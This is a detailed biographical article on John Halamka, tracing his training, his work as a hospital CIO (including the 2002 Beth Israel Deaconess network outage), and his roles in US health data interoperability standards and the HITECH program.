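# John Halamka: from emergency physician and hospital CIO to president of Mayo Clinic Platform

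## A physician who wrote software: training and early work to 1998

John Halamka is an American emergency physician and medical informatics specialist. Since January 2020 he has been president of Mayo Clinic Platform, the arm of the US hospital group Mayo Clinic that works with outside developers, data partners and health systems on digital and AI services. Before that, he ran the computer systems at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, for about twenty years.

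### The vocabulary of hospital computing

A chief information officer (CIO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's computer systems and data. In American hospitals, the job long meant handling payroll and insurance. Berinato's *All Systems Down*, a CIO magazine article about Halamka's hospital in the early 2000s, reports that CIOs had only recently taken on prescription ordering, medical records and laboratory reports, partly because of Halamka and his peers. Halamka was responsible for clinical, financial, administrative and academic computing. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Digital Transformation Is Making Health Care Safer, Faster and Cheaper*, he said the job covered 83 locations, 4,000 doctors and two million patients.

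Medical informatics is the study and design of ways to store, move and use medical information. Even recording a single allergy requires someone to decide which fields the record has and what can go in each. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… John Halamka, MD, MS* (2018), an interview for a US government patient-safety site, Halamka listed what the record of one adverse reaction may need to hold: the substance (a medicine, a food or something in the environment), the nature of the reaction (hives or the far more dangerous anaphylaxis), and perhaps the time, the observer and how certain anyone is. If one software company grades reactions as mild, moderate or severe and another names the reaction itself, their records can't be translated cleanly from one system to the other.

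An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital version of a patient's chart, often with tools for ordering tests and drugs. Halamka thinks the basic things to get right are the lists of a patient's problems, medications and allergies, and he has complained for years that most EHRs are just "digital paper". But they can do more than paper. Daniel Sands, a physician who directed clinical computing staff at Beth Israel Deaconess, told Berinato that when he prescribed by computer, the software checked for allergies, checked the dose and the refill period, and printed educational material for the patient.

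Sands's allergy check is a simple example of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. Such checks take a lot of upkeep. Halamka described the arrangements at his own hospital on Geekdoctor (2008), the blog he wrote as a CIO. A commercial drug database was the basis for the medication safety rules, and a second company supplied guidance on ordering scans, based on American College of Radiology rules. Committees and the pharmacy maintained the dosing limits, alerts and reminders. Maintaining the chemotherapy protocols alone took two full-time nurses.

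Many hospitals could not afford that, so he proposed that they share outside services. When a doctor began to order a drug or a test, the EHR would send the service a summary of the patient and a clinical question. The service would compare the patient's problems, laboratory results and genetic markers with the published evidence. It would then return a ranked list of treatments or tests, with any warnings, while the doctor was still ordering. The doctor would choose and remain responsible for the choice. None of the knowledge companies he named in 2008 could connect to an EHR in this way. *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties* (Pennic, 2026) describes a recent product from Halamka's present organisation that comes fairly close. It is a chat tool inside the EHR that uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots)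 to answer clinicians' questions, with citations to the literature, and it includes 22 clinical calculators.

### Degrees, finished and unfinished

Halamka attended Stanford University from 1980 to 1984 and earned two bachelor's degrees, one in public policy and one in medical microbiology. Mayo Clinic's staff profile of him, which has the fullest list of his education, lists the public policy degree with honours and distinction and the microbiology degree with distinction.

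He then entered the Medical Scientist Training Program, a combined MD-PhD program, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The PhD half was in bioengineering at Berkeley. In a 2014 interview, published in *The marriage between technology and medicine* (Wachter, 2015), Halamka said that his advisers were Harold Varmus and J. Michael Bishop, who later won the Nobel Prize, and that they could not see why he wanted to do engineering.

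Halamka did not finish his PhD at Berkeley. Some accounts mention only the joint programme, which could lead readers to assume he earned two doctorates, but Mayo's profile lists the PhD with the note "did not complete thesis". Shorter biographies are accurate but less explicit. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *John D. Halamka*, for example, mentions "graduate work in bioengineering" without listing a degree for it. He did complete his MD, and *John D Halamka MD* on Doximity, a professional directory for doctors, places him in UCSF's class of 1993, nine years after Stanford.

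Halamka did his residency in emergency medicine at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles County from 1993 to 1996. Berinato reports that this was at the height of the city's gang violence, and that Halamka later drew on the experience when his computers failed.

In 1996 he moved to Boston and joined the Harvard Medical School faculty as an instructor, the lowest rank. He became a full professor in 2011 and moved to Mayo less than 24 years after joining the faculty, so Mayo's profile overstates his record when it describes him as serving "as a professor at Harvard Medical School for 25 years".

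Alongside the Harvard post, he completed an informatics fellowship at Beth Israel Deaconess in 1997 and took a master's degree in medical informatics from the joint Harvard-MIT programme in health sciences and technology. Beth Israel Hospital had merged with Deaconess Hospital in October 1996, and each had its own electronic records. His master's thesis describes CareWeb, his system for retrieving information from both sets of records using web technology and Health Level 7, a standard format for messages between medical systems. It covers the politics of the project as well as the engineering.

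So the earned degrees are two bachelor's, an MD and an MS. Harvard also gave him an honorary master's.

### Circuits, books and a company

Halamka began programming well before he studied medicine. He told Wachter that at 12, in Southern California, he cycled to surplus stores to buy integrated circuits. Defence contractors such as TRW and Hughes Aircraft sold off parts that failed military specifications by the pound. He got the manuals and taught himself analogue and digital logic, then some early programming.

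After that he built an Altair 8800, one of the first home computers, though it is unclear when. In the Wachter interview he said 1979, "when Altair came out with the 8800", but Mims, in *Forrest M. Mims III*, dates the machine's introduction to 1975. In *What AI Can Do* (2026), a podcast from the health policy organisation KFF, Halamka said he had built it 50 years earlier, so around 1976, when he was about 14. The 1976 date fits the machine's history better. On either date he had it before Stanford, where he says he was the first student with a computer. That claim rests on his word and would be hard to check now.

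Library catalogues list three books under Halamka's name from about the time he graduated: *The Best of CP/M Software*, *Real World Unix* and *Espionage in the Silicon Valley*. (CP/M was a common operating system on small computers before the IBM PC took over, and Unix ran on larger shared machines.) He also wrote a regular column for the trade paper *InfoWorld* and was founding technical editor of the magazine *Computer Language*. By one account, he wrote econometrics software for the economist Milton Friedman while a student. Later counts of his books are less reliable. A biography printed with *Discoveries Interview* (2018) credits him with five books on technology. Mayo Clinic's notice of his appointment, some seventeen months later, credits him with a dozen, though it seems unlikely that he published seven more in that time.

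Halamka also founded a company, but accounts of it differ. In one, he founded Ibis Research Labs in 1981, as a Stanford undergraduate, in the basement of the Palo Alto house of Frederick Terman, the engineer who did much to bring industry to the area around Stanford. The firm wrote tax and accounting software for CP/M machines and early IBM PCs, grew to 25 employees, and was sold to its senior managers in 1992. In the account he gave Wachter, he founded a technology start-up while working at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, then gave it up after a medical school adviser told him to choose between the company and his place at the school. He did not name the start-up to Wachter. It may have been a separate firm, or he may have stepped back from Ibis in the 1980s and sold it in 1992, near the end of medical school.

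While training at Harbor-UCLA, Halamka developed software for the hospital. According to the *Discoveries* biography, the most detailed account, he built a hospital-wide knowledge base of policies, procedures and protocols. He also "played an important role" in an online medical record, a quality control system and several teaching systems. Halamka told Wachter that he helped computerise the emergency department until it was "mobile and paperless", and that Los Angeles County named him its Employee of the Year in 1996.

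A paperless emergency department would have been unusual in 1996. Halamka told *Discoveries* that only a tenth of hospitals were fully electronic in the early 2000s. Neither source explains how the systems worked, who else built them, or whether they outlasted his residency. The words "helped" and "played an important role" suggest that he shared the work, and the knowledge base is the only piece that the biography attributes to him alone.

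Tom Delbanco, then chief of general medicine at Beth Israel in Boston, wanted someone who understood both technology and medicine. He put Halamka in charge of quality measurement and data analysis across CareGroup, the hospital's parent organisation. By his own account, Halamka was a month out of his fellowship. His unit was the CareGroup Center for Quality and Value. Mayo's profile expands what seem to be the same initials, CQV, into "Commissioning, Qualification and Validation", which doesn't fit the job he described well. He became the medical center's CIO soon afterwards, in 1997 or 1998 depending on the account. "Back in '97, I actually spent my day writing applications," he told Wachter.

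### Emergency shifts and mushroom calls

Halamka's official biographies have often called him a "practicing" emergency physician, a description that needs some care but fits his first years in Boston. He told Wachter that he was "attending in emergency medicine" while he finished the fellowship, meaning he worked as a fully trained emergency doctor. Doximity lists a Massachusetts medical licence from 1996.

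Halamka seems to have stopped working as an emergency room physician in 2001 to take on a second CIO job, at Harvard Medical School. Berinato reported this after interviewing him in his office at the end of 2002. The report is good evidence because Berinato had access to Halamka, the change was recent, and Berinato, whose article calls him "a star among stars", had no reason to play down his medical work.

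Halamka kept up his work on poisonings. Berinato noted that people still called him when someone had eaten a toxic plant or mushroom. In *Mushroom Season* (2008), a Geekdoctor post, Halamka wrote that he did 200 toxicology consultations a year for patients in New England. A doctor would ring a poison control centre, which passed the call to him. The doctor then photographed the mushroom and the patient with a mobile phone and emailed him the pictures. Halamka identified the species on his BlackBerry, outlined a treatment and followed up on the patient. He had taken four such calls on the day he wrote the post. The season ran from June to October, so if all 200 consultations fell within it, he averaged more than one a day.

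When toddlers had nibbled something on the lawn, a quick identification could spare them activated charcoal, the usual treatment for poisoning. Teenagers looking for hallucinogenic species mostly needed a quiet, dark room and sometimes a drug for anxiety. The deaths were all among educated amateurs who foraged with a field guide. A typical victim made a stroganoff, fell ill twelve hours later, felt better after a few days, and then went into liver and kidney failure when it was too late even for a transplant. Halamka counted all this among his "duties as an Emergency Physician", though none of it required him to be in an emergency department.

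The later biographies add little. The one in *Discoveries* calls him a "practicing emergency physician" in July 2018, two months after PSNet called him "an emergency physician". Mayo's appointment notice, the Harvard Chan page and a Mayo Clinic Press biography from his time as Platform president also use "practicing". But the *Discoveries*, Harvard and Mayo appointment texts share whole sentences about his education almost word for word, so they probably come from one original and should count as one source. None of the four biographies that use "practicing" names an emergency department where he was then working, or gives a year or a number of shifts.

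His formal positions don't establish whether he still sees patients either. Mayo's staff profile lists him as a professor of emergency medicine and a consultant in that department, but his primary appointment is "Consultant, Administration", so the title of consultant at Mayo doesn't prove that he sees patients. His Massachusetts licence, which runs to 2027, allows him to practise there but doesn't show that he does.

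Most probably, his emergency room work ended in 2001 and the word "practicing" was based on the mushroom calls after that. He may have returned for occasional shifts, and it is unclear how long the consultations continued after 2008. More recent biographies use more careful wording. KFF's, from May 2026, and the New York Academy of Sciences' *John Halamka, MD, MS* both call him an "emergency medicine physician" and omit "practicing".

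## Reliable hospital computing: Beth Israel Deaconess and Harvard Medical School

### The midnight call

In 1998 Halamka was working a 2pm-to-2am emergency shift when the hospitals' chief executive called his mobile phone at midnight and told him that he was the next CIO, starting at eight in the morning. This is Halamka's account in *Week One* (2020), a Mayo Clinic Platform post about starting his present job. He had earlier told Wachter that the chief executive, Jim Reinertsen, called because the doctors hated IT and the person running it. There was no interview, and Halamka called his own appointment "an act of administrative malpractice".

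Halamka probably became CIO in 1998. Berinato and Mayo Clinic's profile both give that year, and in Healthcare Innovation's *Embracing Change* (2008), Halamka wrote that he had become CIO ten years before. However, he told Wachter that it was 1997, and MIT Sloan Management Review gives the same year. He was just starting at CareGroup's quality unit in 1997, so he may sometimes count from that job.

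By morning he had a plan to put all of the IT department's resources into moving every application to the web. Three advisers, including Harvard Business School professor Warren McFarlan, warned him that he would fail if he simply told people what they needed, so he held more than 300 listening sessions over the next few weeks. In the 2008 column, he says he met all 300 members of his staff and every senior manager within 30 days.

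The sessions don't seem to have changed his mind about the web, but they gave him an operating plan that began with basic services such as email, storage, electronic test results and networks.

### Records and orders on the web

Halamka had already built one web system, CareWeb. His master's thesis, *Sharing Electronic Patient Records Among Providers via the World Wide Web* (Halamka, 1998), describes a cheaper way to combine merged hospitals' records than the usual central database, which held copies of everything and took a lot of money and staff. A doctor requested a patient's record in an ordinary web browser, and a program called the consolidator passed the request to a small server at each hospital. Each server fetched the data from the local system and returned it in a standard format, and the consolidator merged the replies into one page. No hospital had to replace its software, and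 the doctor saw current data instead of last month's copy.

The first version of CareWeb showed only text: problems, medications, allergies, visits and notes, with no X-rays or heart tracings. The hospitals had no shared patient number, so CareWeb matched people by name, sex, date of birth and their parents' first names. Halamka expected that to work more than 85% of the time.

From 1998 his department applied the same idea more widely, leaving old systems in place and adding web software around them. ADTmag's *Taking paper out of the healthcare system* (2002) describes the ordering system, which replaced all handwritten and spoken orders and was linked to drug-dispensing robots in the pharmacy. Many clinicians had opposed it because they thought it would be slow, so the developers brought doctors, nurses and pharmacists into the project. The system cost $2.5 million to build. eWeek reported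 that it had cut medication errors by 90% on one floor, which is weak evidence of its effect across the whole hospital.

The patient portal, PatientSite, used CareWeb's technology to show patients their own records. CareGroup registered the first users at a single practice in April 2000. Sands and Halamka write in *PatientSite* that patients could read their medication lists and most test results, write to their doctors, see bills, and request appointments, referrals and prescriptions. The site sorted messages by type, so prescription requests could go to office staff and medical questions to the doctor. At first, doctors had to use a hardware token to log in, but two-thirds of the login attempts failed, so CareGroup dropped the tokens.

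Patients could also add to their records. In *Connecting Patients, Providers, and Payers*, Halamka (2005) describes a man whose high blood pressure no drug could control. The man had noted on the site that he took ephedra, a stimulant, five times a day.

By February 2003, the portal had 11,103 active patients and 121 doctors. Doctors had worried about a flood of email, but Sands and Halamka counted only 20 to 40 clinical messages a month for every 100 patients. They calculated that a doctor with 1,500 patients on the portal would get at most 15 a day. The top of their range gives about 20, which is still manageable. By the end of 2010, 22.7% of the health system's patients had enrolled, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Beth Israel Deaconess patient portal usage by the numbers*. Halamka has called PatientSite the country's first personal health record, but Crotty and colleagues, who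 studied its first decade, say only that the health system was among the first in the country to offer secure messaging.

### A network from 1996

The trade magazine *InformationWeek* ranked Halamka's department first among hospitals for innovation two years running. In September 2002 it placed CareGroup 16th on its list of 500 organisations. Berinato reports that in the same month Halamka hired Callisma, a networking firm, to audit the hospital's infrastructure. Callisma's Russell Rusch told him that his network was state-of-the-art "for 1996".

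Rusch meant that the network consisted entirely of switches. A switch connects machines within one network and sends each packet of data towards the recipient's hardware address. If the packet is meant for everyone, or the switch has no record of where the recipient is, it sends copies in every direction. A router connects separate networks and chooses a path between them. It normally doesn't pass on packets meant for everyone, so a flood on one side mostly stays there. Routers cost more than switches. CareGroup had no routing in the core of its network, and since the merger it had kept plugging new sites into the old Beth Israel switch.

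Engineers usually join switches by more than one cable, in case one breaks. The spare cables create loops, and a packet meant for everyone can circulate indefinitely, multiplying as it goes. The spanning tree protocol prevents this. It makes one switch the root, which sends short control messages at regular intervals. The other switches use those messages to find their shortest path to the root and block the spare links. If a path breaks, they recalculate and open a spare.

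Each control message carries an age, which rises at every switch it passes, and switches discard messages that are too old. The default timings assume that no two switches are more than seven hops apart, where a hop is one step from switch to switch. Parts of CareGroup's network were ten hops from the root. Halamka explained this two weeks after the crash in an email to networking engineer Robert Love, who forwarded it to an IEEE standards mailing list. The main cause was the imaging network, which carried X-rays and scans.

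At ten hops, control messages could arrive late or not at all. A switch that stops receiving them can treat a blocked link as the only way through and open it, which creates a loop. The hop limit applies only to these messages. Ordinary data could cross ten hops without trouble until a loop formed, which is probably why the imaging network had been connected since 1998 without bringing the hospital down. Berinato instead compares the protocol to a traffic policeman who sees only seven junctions ahead, so that data reaching the eighth gets lost.

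### Four days in November 2002

On Wednesday 13 November, a researcher was sharing a very large data set with colleagues. At about 1.45pm Halamka noticed that email was slow. Barnard (2002) writes in the Boston Globe report *Beth Israel Deaconess copes with a massive computer crash* that Halamka rang the researcher, who pulled his plug out of the wall. By then the data was already looping.

With Halamka's agreement, the network team began shutting off parts of the network to find the fault. Each shutdown changed the network's layout, so the remaining switches had to recalculate their paths. That took so much of their processing power that they stopped forwarding traffic, and the whole network went down. Within 15 minutes the team had turned everything back on. At 9pm they identified a spanning tree loop and cut the spare links, the standard remedy. The network then seemed fine, but only because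 most of the staff had gone home.

The network failed again on Thursday morning. The team spent seven hours trying to set up routing between the core and the outlying hospitals but never got it to work. At about 4pm they called in Cisco, which made the equipment. Cisco's engineers wanted to check 25,000 ports, but their queries had to travel over the same clogged network. Somebody found old modems in a closet, and the engineers used them to dial in to the core switches. By 9pm they had traced the loop to the imaging network.

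Cisco flew in a router to put between the imaging network and the core. Spanning tree stops at a router, so the imaging network's extra hops no longer counted. The hospital network still failed on Friday morning, and at 10am Halamka and the chief operating officer, Michael Epstein, shut it down. On Saturday the team found two more places that were eight hops out, and built a new core with routing. A faulty network card and a software fault caused further trouble overnight. Halamka declared business as usual at noon on Monday.

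Restarting the applications took longer. There were more than 120, and some had no recovery plan, according to two of CareGroup's IT managers in AuntMinnie's *Days-long downtime spurs disaster recovery tune-up*. Staff wrote the missing plans over the weekend and brought systems back from Monday to Wednesday. Most accounts put the outage at about four days. Becker's Hospital Review's *Beth Israel Deaconess CIO Dr. John Halamka on Learning From Mistakes* gives 15 days, but no other account supports that figure.

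### Delays, paper and the question of harm

Laboratory results that normally reached doctors within 45 minutes took up to five hours. On Thursday Daniel Sands was treating a woman in intensive care whose blood salts were dangerously low, and he needed each result before he could adjust her treatment. She survived, but Sands told Berinato that he had been scared.

According to Massachusetts health department documents cited by Berinato, the emergency department closed from 3.50pm to 7.50pm that day. But Kilbridge (2003) writes in *Computer Crash*, a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the department stayed open and emergency admissions continued at their usual rate. The state documents are hard to dismiss because they give exact times. Berinato also writes that the department "diverted traffic", so it may have turned ambulances away but kept treating people who were already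 there or walked in.

On Friday the hospital went back to paper, with about 450 patients on the wards. Older doctors and nurses managed well, but many interns had never written an order by hand and needed lessons. Runners, including the hospital's chief executive, Paul Levy, collected the laboratory's 3,000 daily results from plastic bins. Billing worth $3 million a day stopped. Even so, many clinicians found paper easier than a network that worked only intermittently, because they could enter an order on the computer and not know whether it had arrived.

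In *The CareGroup Network Outage* (2008), a Geekdoctor post, Halamka wrote that "no patients were harmed". According to Diagnostic Imaging's *It's 1984 when electrons stop flowing*, his colleague Alice Lee told a conference that care had been delayed but that a review found no effect on clinical outcomes. Neither explained who did the review or how harm was assessed. The claim may well be true, but Sands's patient was at risk while he waited for her results.

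### Whose fault it was

Three weeks after the crash, Halamka told Berinato that he had made the mistake of taking the network for granted while he watched the data centre, the storage and, after the September 2001 attacks, the backups. He described the network as "extension cords to extension cords".

He was harder on himself in 2008. He wrote that the root cause was "my lack of enterprise network infrastructure knowledge", not the network budget, which after years of losses had been $50,000 for a $2 billion organisation. He hadn't understood spanning tree and had approved changes that made the flood worse. The engineer who ran the network team kept much of what he knew to himself and was unfamiliar with current practice, but Halamka had put off replacing him for fear of causing an outage. He also thought the team should have stopped the flood and then undone all its changes instead of adding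 new ones.

The two accounts differ. Berinato puts the researcher's data at several gigabytes, while Halamka wrote in his post that it was hundreds. Halamka also wrote that the network failed before Callisma had finished documenting it, whereas Berinato describes a completed audit. Barnard reports that hospital officials approved a consultant's plan to overhaul the network on 1 October, six weeks before the crash. Most likely Callisma had reported its conclusions but was still documenting the network and preparing the repairs. Rusch also knew of similar slowdowns in the preceding months, some lasting two hours. Halamka's statement that "I did not know what I did not know" was therefore true of the engineering, but he knew by October that the network needed replacing.

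In *Spanning tree melt down*, a discussion on a mailing list for network operators, Golding (2002) complained that the hospital had put Halamka, an emergency doctor, in charge of a critical system when good engineers were out of work. Sean Donelan had answered a similar complaint the day before, saying he suspected that Halamka knew more about networks than several of the people posting. Another member, wb8foz, asked Golding whether he had read Halamka's résumé, while granting that Halamka was not Donelan's equal.

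In 2008, Halamka more or less conceded that he hadn't known enough about networks. But the specialist already running the network team didn't know how to build a properly routed network either. An outside review a few years earlier would probably have helped more than a different CIO.

Accounts also differ somewhat on how unusual the hospital was. Kilbridge, who advised hospitals on computing, thought the same thing could have happened at many American medical centers, but Rusch hadn't seen a network so out of date in several years.

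### Reliability after the crash

Halamka told Barnard that in November 2002 the hospital had a backup for its backup generator, and that its servers wrote data to five different disks. Two separate lines connected the computer centre to the main campuses. No data was lost, but nobody could reach it because both lines were clogged. The disaster plan was little help, since it dated from preparations for the year 2000 and didn't cover a network failure.

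A backup protects against the loss of one part, but it helps much less when the fault can spread to the spare or when engineers need the broken system to repair it. Most of the changes that Berinato, Barnard, AuntMinnie and Halamka's own post describe deal with those two problems, or with people and money.

| Weakness in 2002 | Change afterwards |
|---|---|
| One switched network, so a flood could reach everything | Routing in the core, and a $3 million plan for a parallel set of cables and switches |
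| Equipment past its useful life | Yearly capital funding and scheduled replacement |
| Configuration known mainly to one engineer | Up-to-date network diagrams and a record of every change |
| Changes with no formal review | A weekly review board that includes Cisco, with network changes only from 2am to 5am at weekends |
| Diagnostic tools that needed a working network | Modems for reaching the switches by telephone |
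| Old contact lists and missing paper forms | Quarterly checks of downtime plans, and periodic drills |

Donelan also cautioned that using spare equipment to keep a system always available often makes faults harder to find. He wrote that a simpler design that fails in simple ways can be better. CareGroup's spare links were an example, since they made loops possible.

Years later Halamka told MIT Sloan Management Review that his systems averaged six minutes of downtime a year, which means they were up about 99.999% of the time. He didn't say which systems or years the figure covered.

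Halamka also had to answer for a privacy failure. A doctor bought a laptop, copied his email onto it and left it in his office, where someone stole it. Halamka told Wachter that by 2014 the case had cost more than $500,000, and that he had persuaded the board to spend $5 million a year on data security and hire 14 people to work on it. He described what may be the same incident to Becker's Hospital Review, though in that account the doctor lost the device. "He lost it, but I was accountable for it," he said, adding that setting rules on personal devices faster could have prevented it.

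Halamka's 2008 post is still the fullest account of the crash from the person in charge. Business schools also teach the crash. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Class 12* (2005) assigns a Harvard case study on CareGroup and asks students what else they would recommend to the chief executive, the board and Halamka. In *A Protagonist at the Harvard Business School* (2012), Halamka wrote that he sometimes sat at the back of the classroom while students judged his performance. They tended to think he should have asked for help sooner.

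### The half-time job at Harvard Medical School

For most of these years, Halamka was also CIO of Harvard Medical School. According to Mayo's profile, he held that post from 2002 to 2012 and was the school's associate dean for technology from 2000 to 2012. The CIO job was half-time and involved a different kind of computing, because the school's scientists needed machines for research, while the hospital's doctors needed systems for patient records and orders.

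In July 2011, Halamka announced that he would step down as CIO of Harvard Medical School. In *Preparing for the Future of IT at HMS* (2011), a post on his Geekdoctor blog, he explained that analysing whole genomes and microscope images now took petabytes of storage and thousands of processors. He thought the school needed a full-time CIO who specialised in such systems. His hospital work was also growing, because health reform required doctors and hospitals to share more data and measure the cost and quality of care. He promised to help find a successor and to keep advising the dean. After that, he planned to spend more time on health information exchange at Beth Israel Deaconess, in Massachusetts and nationally.

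## Interoperability: state and national standards for health data

Since the late 1990s, Halamka had been working outside his own hospital on interoperability, the ability of separate computer systems to exchange data and use what they receive. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Halamka (2006) compared medicine with banking. He could withdraw cash anywhere in the world with a card from a small New England bank, but Boston teaching hospitals across the street from each other couldn't exchange his medical records electronically. Buying more EHRs would not have fixed this, since by his figures 52% of clinicians in Massachusetts already had them, compared with 18% nationally.

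### What it takes to send a medication list

Halamka told the senators that patients over 80 take an average of ten medicines. If one of these patients leaves one hospital and later arrives at another, the hospitals must agree on a transport method, a format and a set of codes before the second hospital's software can use the patient's medication list.

The transport method gets the medication list securely to the right address. Many American hospitals later used Direct, a kind of secure email, for this. The format sets where the receiving software finds each drug's name, dose and start date. The codes give each entry the same meaning at both hospitals. One hospital may write Tylenol and the other acetaminophen, and software can't match the two names unless both hospitals use a shared code. RxNorm supplies such codes for drugs, LOINC for laboratory tests and SNOMED CT for diagnoses.

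Transport alone gives a doctor a useful document to read, but the computer can't check a new prescription against it. The layers also overlap. In 2014, a federal committee planned separate workgroups for vocabulary, document structure and transport. One member, Wes Rishel, responded that structure and vocabulary had turned out to be inseparable, according to the HIT Standards Committee's *Summary of the April 24, 2014 Meeting* (2014). For instance, a drug code may already include the tablet's strength, so the format has to specify whether to repeat it.

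### Insurance transactions in New England

Halamka's first exchange network, the New England Healthcare EDI (electronic data interchange) Network, or NEHEN, dealt with insurance. Its members later changed "EDI" in the name to "Exchange". Halamka's slides *Regional Approaches to HIPAA Compliance* (2001) date the first talks to October 1997, the pilot to April 1998 and incorporation to November 1999.

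Halamka was running the network by 2001, but he did not start it. Baseline, a technology magazine, reports that Christopher Macmanus, his predecessor as CareGroup's CIO, took part in its formative stages before leaving at the end of 1998.

An earlier attempt at exchange, which had required every hospital and doctor to send patient data to one giant central computer, "utterly failed", Halamka said. NEHEN had no central database. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Care Network Gets Big Payoff From a Simple Solution* describes how each member kept its own software and added a translator, which put messages into the standard form that a 1996 federal law was about to require. A clinic could then request a patient's details from an insurer's computer before sending a bill. Insurers often rejected claims because the clinic had written "Mike" and their own records had "Michael".

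NEHEN had no power over anyone who stayed out. Each member had one vote and paid $6,000 a month towards running it. They joined because both hospitals and insurers were losing money on paperwork.

Halamka told the newspaper that the cost of a transaction had fallen from $2.62 to 10 cents, and that CareGroup had saved $10 million after spending $250,000 on translation software. In his slides, he credited a referral system that ran over NEHEN with $6.2 million from fewer visits to specialists and $4 million from keeping more referrals inside CareGroup. If those sums make up the $10 million, the savings came mainly from managing where patients went rather than from cheaper paperwork. The slides compare only before and after, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

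The network itself lasted, and by 2010 it linked more than 55 hospitals and carried over 8 million transactions a month, according to Harvard Pilgrim, one of its member insurers.

### Choosing national standards under Bush

Clinical data was harder to standardise because more than a dozen American organisations were writing standards for it, some in competition. In October 2005 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body, a contract to support the Healthcare Information Technology Standards Panel (HITSP). Halamka chaired the panel from the start. BioSpace's *New Healthcare Information Technology Standards Panel Formed Under Contract By DHHS*, a reprint of ANSI's announcement, names him as chair. Some biographies say he became chair in 2004, but he told the Senate that the panel dated from 2005.

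The chair of HITSP had little formal power. Under HITSP's draft charter (2005), ANSI appointed the chair, subject to approval by the federal health IT office and a majority of the panel. The chair ran the meetings and represented the panel to outsiders but had no vote.

HITSP mostly chose among existing standards. An advisory group to the HHS secretary picked a task, and HITSP's technical committees listed every standard that might serve it. They removed overlaps and referred any gaps to the organisations that wrote standards. The full panel ratified the choices, the public commented, and the committees then helped write what Halamka called a "cookbook" for software developers. In May 2006 the panel cut the number of candidate standards for exchanging medication, laboratory, allergy and demographic data from 570 to 180. Halamka expected to get down to a few dozen by the end of June.

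Government Technology reports that the results went to the advisory group and then to the secretary for acceptance. According to a 2008 HITSP presentation, federal agencies had to use the standards accepted through this process. Private hospitals did not have to, and HITSP could not give them a reason to do so, although a certification body had promised to test products against the standards.

### Paying for "meaningful use"

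Congress passed the HITECH Act (Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health) in February 2009 as part of President Obama's economic stimulus. The act paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified electronic health records if they showed "meaningful use" of them.

*Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, a study of the act's effect on venture capital, describes the scheme's three stages, each more demanding than the last. Stage 1 covered recording and reporting clinical information, and doctors had to meet 15 core objectives. Stage 2 required more of the software and pushed clinicians to use the information to improve care. From 2015, clinicians who had not taken part lost some of their federal reimbursement. Over the life of the programme, 98% of hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion, while 60% of eligible office-based providers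 received $16.2 billion, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services*, a 2026 paper.

The stimulus law also created two advisory committees on health information technology (HIT). The HIT Policy Committee worked on goals, and the HIT Standards Committee recommended the standards for reaching them. Sources differ on Halamka's title on the Standards Committee. When HHS (2009) announced the members that May, it listed Jonathan Perlin, a hospital company executive, as chair and Halamka as "Co-Chair", a title Halamka kept using. But HHS's *Notification of the Establishment of the HIT Standards Committee* (2009) provides for a chair and a vice chair, and the committee's 2014 minutes list him as "Vice Chairperson". Vice chair is the better description. When Perlin stepped down in April 2014, a federal official became chair and Halamka began running the meetings.

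The committee advised the National Coordinator, the head of the federal health IT office, but the HHS secretary decided what to adopt. It first met on 15 May 2009. The following January, HHS's *Health Information Technology* (2010) set out the first federal standards and certification criteria for EHRs, to support Stage 1, which began in 2011. The committee reviewed that rule, and Perlin (2010) sent its comments to the government in March.

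The payments gave this advice far more weight than HITSP's. Software companies had to build in the adopted standards to get their EHRs certified, and hospitals needed a certified EHR to receive the payments. Halamka's was one of these hospitals, so he was advising on rules that his own department had to meet. At the April 2014 meeting, he announced that his hospital had completed certification for Stage 2. He also complained that the certification timetable left too little time to install the software properly, and that the Policy Committee often set goals without enough thought for their impact.

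He stayed almost seven years. In *The December 2015 HIT Standards Committee Meeting* (Halamka, 2015), he wrote that the meeting of 20 January 2016 would be his last.

### The Massachusetts exchange

Massachusetts meanwhile planned a network for clinical records. Its HIT-HIE Advisory Committee (HIE stands for health information exchange) began work on 15 June 2011, according to *The Massachusetts HIT-HIE Advisory Committee* (2011), a post on Halamka's blog. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2012) plan sent to the federal government describes the co-chairs only as the CIO of the state health office and the CIO of a large teaching hospital. A Health Catalyst biography names Halamka as co-chair, which is consistent with the second description.

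This committee was also advisory. More than 80 people in five workgroups studied technology, law, finance and the concerns of clinicians and patients, but the state's Health IT Council made the decisions.

The state started with the easier task of letting one clinician send a record to another using Direct, which needed no new consent rules. The exchange went live on 16 October 2012, when nine organisations sent messages. A second phase would let an emergency doctor search for a patient's records, which is harder because the doctor may not know where they are. According to the Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative's *Technology Advisory Group February Meeting* (2013), the exchange would match the patient against a statewide index and list only the organisations that held records and had the patient's authorisation to respond. The doctor would then request the record from one of them.

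By February 2013 the council had absorbed the advisory committee, and Halamka had moved to a technology advisory group. Minutes from the Commonwealth of Massachusetts list him as a member of the council itself in 2016.

### Did the money work?

HITECH almost certainly got hospitals to buy EHRs. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that could receive its payments with 851 that could not, from 2008 to 2015. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* and the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) give the main figures.

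| Hospitals | Yearly rise in EHR adoption before the payments | Yearly rise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Ineligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points |

The eligible group sped up by 11 points a year and the ineligible group by 3.2. The payments may explain the difference of nearly 8 points a year.

The ineligible hospitals are an imperfect control group. The American Hospital Association (2016) lists them as rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals, whose needs and budgets differ from those of a general hospital. The eligible group was already moving faster before any money arrived, and other changes in health policy could have affected the two groups differently. Still, these differences would have to be large to explain the whole gap.

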